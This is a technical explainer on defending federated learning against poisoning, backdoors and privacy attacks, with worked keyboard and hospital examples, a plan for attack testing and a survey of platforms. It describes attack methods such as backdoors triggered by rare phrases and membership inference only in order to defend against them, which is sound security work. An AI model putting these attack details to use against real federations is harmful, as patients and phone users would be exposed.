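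## Choosing and testing defences against both classes

A defender can turn the evidence about individual attacks into a choice of defences in six steps:

1. State whom the system trusts: what a hostile client, server, eavesdropper or user could do, and how many clients an attacker could plausibly control.
2. Rank the threats of both classes in a single list, by the harm each would do and how easily someone could carry it out.
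3. Choose a defence for each threat near the top.
4. Check how each defence affects the other class.
5. Test all the defences together, using attacks designed to get round them.
6. Decide what to monitor after release, and who may see the results.

Dang and colleagues point out that assumptions about trust determine whether a defence such as secure aggregation or robust aggregation is appropriate. These assumptions also affect how the threats rank, because a server that receives individual updates can try to read them without breaking into anything, whereas a poisoner first needs control of a client.

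The table is for the fourth step. "None" means little or no effect. "Hinders" means the defence makes the attack easier or weakens other defences against it.

| Defence | Attacks on overall accuracy | Backdoors | Server reading individual updates | Membership inference from the released model | Inference of group properties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clipping by the server | Helps | Helps, less so for rare inputs | None | None | None |
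| Robust rule on visible updates | Helps, unless attackers blend in | Helps in some cases | Hinders | None | Hinders |
| Secure aggregation | Hinders | Hinders | Helps | None | Hides the client, not the group |
| Length proofs added to secure aggregation | Helps | Helps, less so for rare inputs | None | None | None |
| Noise added by each client | Hinders | Hinders most filters | Helps | Helps | None |
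| Noise added by a trusted party after filtering | None | Helps a little | None | Helps | None |
| Trusted hardware | None alone, but allows filtering | None alone, but allows filtering | Helps | None | Hides the client, not the group |

Clipping doesn't prevent reconstruction because it shortens an update without changing its direction, and some search attacks use only the direction. A "Hinders" entry is acceptable if that threat poses little risk to the federation, so the right combination of defences differs between deployments.

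### A keyboard model trained on a million phones

The operator of this keyboard knows little about the phones' owners, and the owners' main privacy concern is the operator's server. Suppose an attacker could control 100 phones, or 0.01% of the total, the limit Shejwalkar and colleagues propose for altered updates in a large federation.

The most serious threat is the server reading what people type, since attacks can recover text even after several local training steps. Private text that the released model has memorised ranks second, because every phone receives that model. A backdoor that makes the model suggest a brand name ranks third. A general loss of accuracy ranks last, because 100 phones have little influence and ordinary tests would probably reveal it.

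The best choice is trusted hardware that clips each phone's contribution, combines the contributions and then adds noise. The noise should hide a phone's whole contribution, which *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025) describes as a natural unit to protect in federations of devices. Secure aggregation alone would not fully protect privacy. In *Improving Gboard language models via private federated analytics*, Sun and Sun (2024) explain that when Google used it to find new words, the combined result could still expose a unique string, such as a credit card number.

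Google's experience supports this choice. Daly and colleagues compared an English Gboard model trained in trusted hardware with the production model, using 3.5 million devices in each group. Typing speed and the rate at which people changed suggestions were about the same. Training in trusted hardware took three weeks instead of two months, and the privacy budget, measured in zero-concentrated differential privacy (zCDP), fell from 0.641 to 0.215. A smaller budget means stronger privacy.

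With Gaussian noise, an attacker could identify at most about 2.5% of participating phones under the old budget and at most about 0.7% under the new one, at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. At δ = 10⁻¹⁰, the budgets correspond to ε values of about 8.3 and 4.7. These values make the guarantees look weaker than they are, because a single ε describes only part of each guarantee.

Much of the improvement came from scheduling. Under the old system, a phone could contribute to up to eight of 5,000 rounds, sometimes only 561 rounds apart. The new system collects all the data first, so it could limit each phone to three rounds, at least 1,822 rounds apart. For the same budget of 0.232, this cut the required noise multiplier from 9.54 to 5.16.

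A federation of a million phones can't simply copy these settings. Google had 11.8 million uploads for the English model, whereas 5,000 rounds of 6,500 phones would use each of the million phones about 33 times. If the noise is independent in each round, the amount needed grows with the square root of the number of uses, so 33 uses would need about 3.3 times as much noise as three. Limiting each phone to three uses would allow only 461 rounds. The operator must train for fewer rounds or accept a weaker guarantee.

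The same limit restricts poisoning. In 461 rounds, 100 malicious phones would make at most 300 contributions, each with a weight of 1/6,500. If the server applies the average without enlarging it, their direct effect would total less than 5% of one maximum-length update. With 10,000 malicious phones, the total would be about 4.6 maximum-length updates. Checking that each upload comes from a genuine phone is therefore an important part of the defence.

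A robust rule would add little protection against 100 phones, and it might discard contributions from people who write in an unusual dialect. It would also change how much noise the system needs. If the hardware used Krum, for example, one phone could determine the entire result, so noise calibrated for an average of 6,500 phones would be far too small.

The main drawback is reliance on the hardware, since phones upload encrypted text instead of keeping it. In *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation*, Gascón and Raykova (2026) report that researchers regularly find side-channel flaws, which reveal data through clues such as timing, and expect to find more. Their system for Google adds cryptographic aggregation to keep individual data hidden even inside the hardware, but it computes aggregate statistics and can't train a model on uploaded text. The hardware approach is also limited in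 scale, as Daly and colleagues have so far used it to train models of up to 10 million parameters.

The most serious remaining threat is a hardware flaw that exposes what people typed. A backdoor triggered by a rare phrase is also possible, because it may need only a small change to the model. The operator should monitor the number of uploads per device, the privacy budget spent and the model's suggestions for a fixed list of sensitive phrases. Outsiders should watch the public log for new programs with permission to process the data.

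### A clinical model shared by twenty hospitals

Twenty hospitals would be a fairly large clinical federation. Seven hospitals are testing the DataTools4Heart platform with real clinical data, according to ICT&health's *European hospitals test federated cardiology data platform* (September 2026).

*Federated Learning Privacy* (Zhao, Bagchi and colleagues, 2024) associates small federations of institutions with higher trust. But a hospital with honest staff can still have a compromised computer or mislabelled records. In a federation of 20 equally weighted hospitals, one bad hospital supplies 5% of the combined update in every round, so the federation should plan for two bad hospitals. It should also assume that the coordinator is honest but curious.

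Membership inference ranks first if a patient's presence in the data reveals a diagnosis. The coordinator could attempt it using individual updates, and the other hospitals could attempt it using successive versions of the model. Deliberate or accidental poisoning is a close second because a wrong answer from the model could harm a patient.

A suitable combination again uses trusted hardware, but with a robust rule inside it:

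1. Each hospital calculates one gradient per patient, clips it to a fixed length, averages the results and sends the encrypted average.
2. The hardware takes the trimmed mean, dropping the two highest and two lowest values for each parameter.
3. The hardware adds enough noise to hide any one patient and releases only the result.

Multi-Krum is an alternative, and *Byzantine Machine Learning*, by Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues, gives the first proof that it is robust. However, the trimmed mean is easier to combine with privacy noise. If one patient's record changes a hospital's value, the trimmed mean of the remaining 16 values changes by at most a sixteenth as much. Under Multi-Krum, the same record could change which hospitals the rule selects, so the result could change sharply and would need more noise.

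Boudou and colleagues' formula for local noise shows the benefit of adding noise last. Suppose each hospital has 10,000 patients, the model has a million parameters and training takes 100 rounds, with ε = 1, δ = 0.00001 and a clipping limit of 1. If each hospital added its own noise, the noise in every update would have a length of 9.6, while an honest gradient has a length of at most 1. Averaging 20 such updates would reduce the noise only to about 2.1. Noise added after the trimmed mean needs a length of only 0.6, and the trimmed mean can compare the hospitals' updates before noise hides their differences.

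This example assumes hospitals of equal size. If the smallest had only 1,000 patients, each patient there would have ten times as much influence on the hospital's average, and the noise would have to be ten times larger. A patient treated at two hospitals would also get weaker protection.

NVIDIA FLARE, a platform designed for institutions, could support part of this design. NVIDIA's *FLARE Confidential Federated AI* describes aggregation inside trusted hardware. But FLARE lets each hospital set its own privacy rules, which override a training job's settings. If one hospital added much more noise than the others, the trimmed mean would discard many of its values. The hospitals therefore need to agree to let the trusted hardware add the noise, although they give up some local control by doing so.

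One of FLARE's noise filters also shows why hospitals need to track the total privacy budget. NVIDIA's *Differential Privacy in FLARE* explains that the filter adds the ε of three phases in every round. If each phase used an ε of 0.1, the total would reach 30 after 100 rounds. That total covers only the filter, not the whole training procedure.

The design requires more computing and reduces accuracy. Hospitals must calculate a gradient for every patient, and because they send only one gradient per round, training takes more rounds than with FedAvg. The trimmed mean may repeatedly discard values from a hospital with unusual patients. Boutros warns that federated learning can introduce unexpected imbalances in accuracy, so the hospitals should measure accuracy separately at each site.

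The main remaining threat is a backdoor for a rare condition, especially if only the malicious hospital treats it. Trusted hardware at each hospital could reduce this risk. Daly and colleagues describe how Intel's OpenFL system uses such hardware to check which training program a client ran. A malicious hospital could still falsify its records but couldn't choose its update freely.

For monitoring, each hospital should test new models on its own patients, including those with rare conditions. The hardware could also count how often it discards each hospital's values. Publishing these counts would help find a poisoner but could also reveal which hospital has unusual patients, so each hospital should see only its own count. The privacy budget has to cover that release too.

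### Testing the combination

A filter and a source of privacy noise can each pass a separate test and still fail together, so every attack should target the same build with all the defences on. The test plan has five parts:

1. Fix the model, clipping limit, noise, aggregation rule and number of rounds. Any later change means repeating the tests.
2. Train without attackers. Compare the result with plain averaging and, for hospitals, with models that each site trains alone.
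3. Run poisoning attacks designed for this build, over the full number of rounds. Two hospitals might send values just inside the range that the trimmed mean keeps, while 100 phones might upload false text containing a rare phrase. Some attackers should also break the rules, for example by skipping clipping.
4. Attack privacy in those same runs from every position. The operator's attack should use everything that leaves the hardware, including logs and timing. One hospital should also try membership poisoning against another hospital's patients.
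5. Repeat the attacks with one assumption broken, such as hardware that leaks updates or twice the expected number of malicious clients.

The people designing the attacks need the source code and time to adjust their methods. Kuehne-Schlinkert's audit, for example, stopped working once the attackers adapted to it.

A few failed attacks are weak evidence of safety. If a poisoning attack fails in all of ten runs, its true success rate could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. If it fails in all of thirty runs, the upper limit falls to about 10%. Membership tests also need many non-members.

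Any of these results should stop a release:

| Result | Reason to stop |
|---|---|
| A membership attack exceeds the formal limit | The code or the privacy calculation contains an error. |
| Someone can read a client's data or update outside the hardware | The main privacy defence has failed. |
| A planned-for number of attackers can plant a backdoor that works more often than the model's ordinary errors on the same inputs | The attacker can choose whom the model fails. |
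| Under attack, the shared model is worse for a hospital than the hospital's own model | That hospital would be safer training alone. |
| Without any attack, the defences make the model much worse for one group | The defences may be removing honest data. |

For the hospitals, ε = 1 means that no membership attack should find more than about 0.27% of members at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, or 27 people in a test with 10,000 members. An attack that found 100 would be strong evidence of a mistake, even if the model were highly accurate. Finding fewer than 27 would not prove that the guarantee holds, because a better attack might find more.

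The thresholds for the third and fifth criteria require judgement. The operator of a keyboard app might accept a model that suggests one brand slightly more often, but a hospital shouldn't accept a backdoor that hides tumours. The defender should set these thresholds before seeing the results, since a team close to release may be tempted to loosen them.

### What platforms and operators use

All 14 platforms in the March 2026 survey by Chen and colleagues offer privacy tools. Twelve offer differential privacy, seven offer secure aggregation and one offers trusted hardware. The survey lists a robust aggregation rule for only three platforms, IBM FL, FedScope and Flower. Chen and colleagues class six of the 14, including Flower, as simulators only. Of the eight they list as supporting real deployments, only IBM FL and FedScope have such a rule.

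Flower, an open-source framework, now has a larger set of robust rules than the survey lists. Its *strategy* documentation includes Krum, Multi-Krum, Bulyan, the median and the trimmed mean, as well as four tools for central differential privacy. However, not all of Flower's defences work together. Krum needs the individual updates, but the secure aggregation described in the *SecAggPlusWorkflow* documentation gives the server only a weighted average.

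The survey does not include FLARE. In its current security overview, NVIDIA names poisoning and backdoors among the critical concerns. The six areas of protection it lists cover identity, communication, data privacy, auditing, unsafe components and trusted hardware, but not robust aggregation. Identity checks and audits can discourage a malicious hospital or help to trace one, but they don't limit the effect of a harmful update from an approved site.

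Google has published the most detailed recent accounts of privacy protection in production. Google Research's *Advances in private training for production on-device language models* reports that a Spanish keyboard model had a formal privacy guarantee in 2022, with ε = 8.9. *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues, October 2025) describes using trusted hardware to analyse data from many devices. Slides published by USENIX give a user-level ε of 1 for one such task, but also describe speed and memory as significant obstacles to using larger models. Keyboard training followed in September 2026.

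Secure aggregation has been harder to use in practice. Gascón and Raykova report that Google deployed two generations of it at scale, but that its use remained limited because phones had to stay online through several rounds of messages. Their new protocol needs only one message from each phone, although small groups of phones still help with decryption.

Google's accounts contain much less about poisoning. Daly and colleagues mention it only when describing OpenFL. Google may still have defences against it, since operators have good reasons not to publish how they detect attackers.

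### Neglect or a fair reading of the risks

The emphasis on privacy is mostly reasonable for large federations of phones, because the server handles everyone's data in every round, while a poisoner has to control many phones to gain much influence. The survey also understates protection against poisoning. Differential privacy for whole clients includes clipping, so a platform can limit harmful updates even if it lists no robust rule.

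Chen and colleagues say that defences against poisoning are rarely used because they are complex and need more computing power and extra infrastructure. This explains why elaborate defences are rarely used better than it explains the low use of the median or trimmed mean, which are simple to calculate. Conflict with privacy tools is probably another reason, since an operator who uses secure aggregation can't apply either of these simpler defences in the usual way.

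Chen and colleagues also sensibly advise operators to measure their own risks before adopting heavy defences. But their published results are weak evidence that poisoning is a minor problem, because they cover only backdoors in federations of consumer devices. A lack of known incidents would also be weak evidence, because a successful backdoor can leave accuracy on ordinary inputs unchanged.

On platforms for institutions, the imbalance looks more like neglect. A hospital in a round of 20 has 325 times the weight of a phone in a round of 6,500, and it can take part in every round. Even with clipping, it still has 5% of the total influence. Contracts make deliberate attacks less likely, but they don't prevent intrusions or labelling mistakes. A platform for hospitals should therefore offer at least one robust rule that works inside its trusted hardware, with instructions for calibrating the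 privacy noise to that rule.
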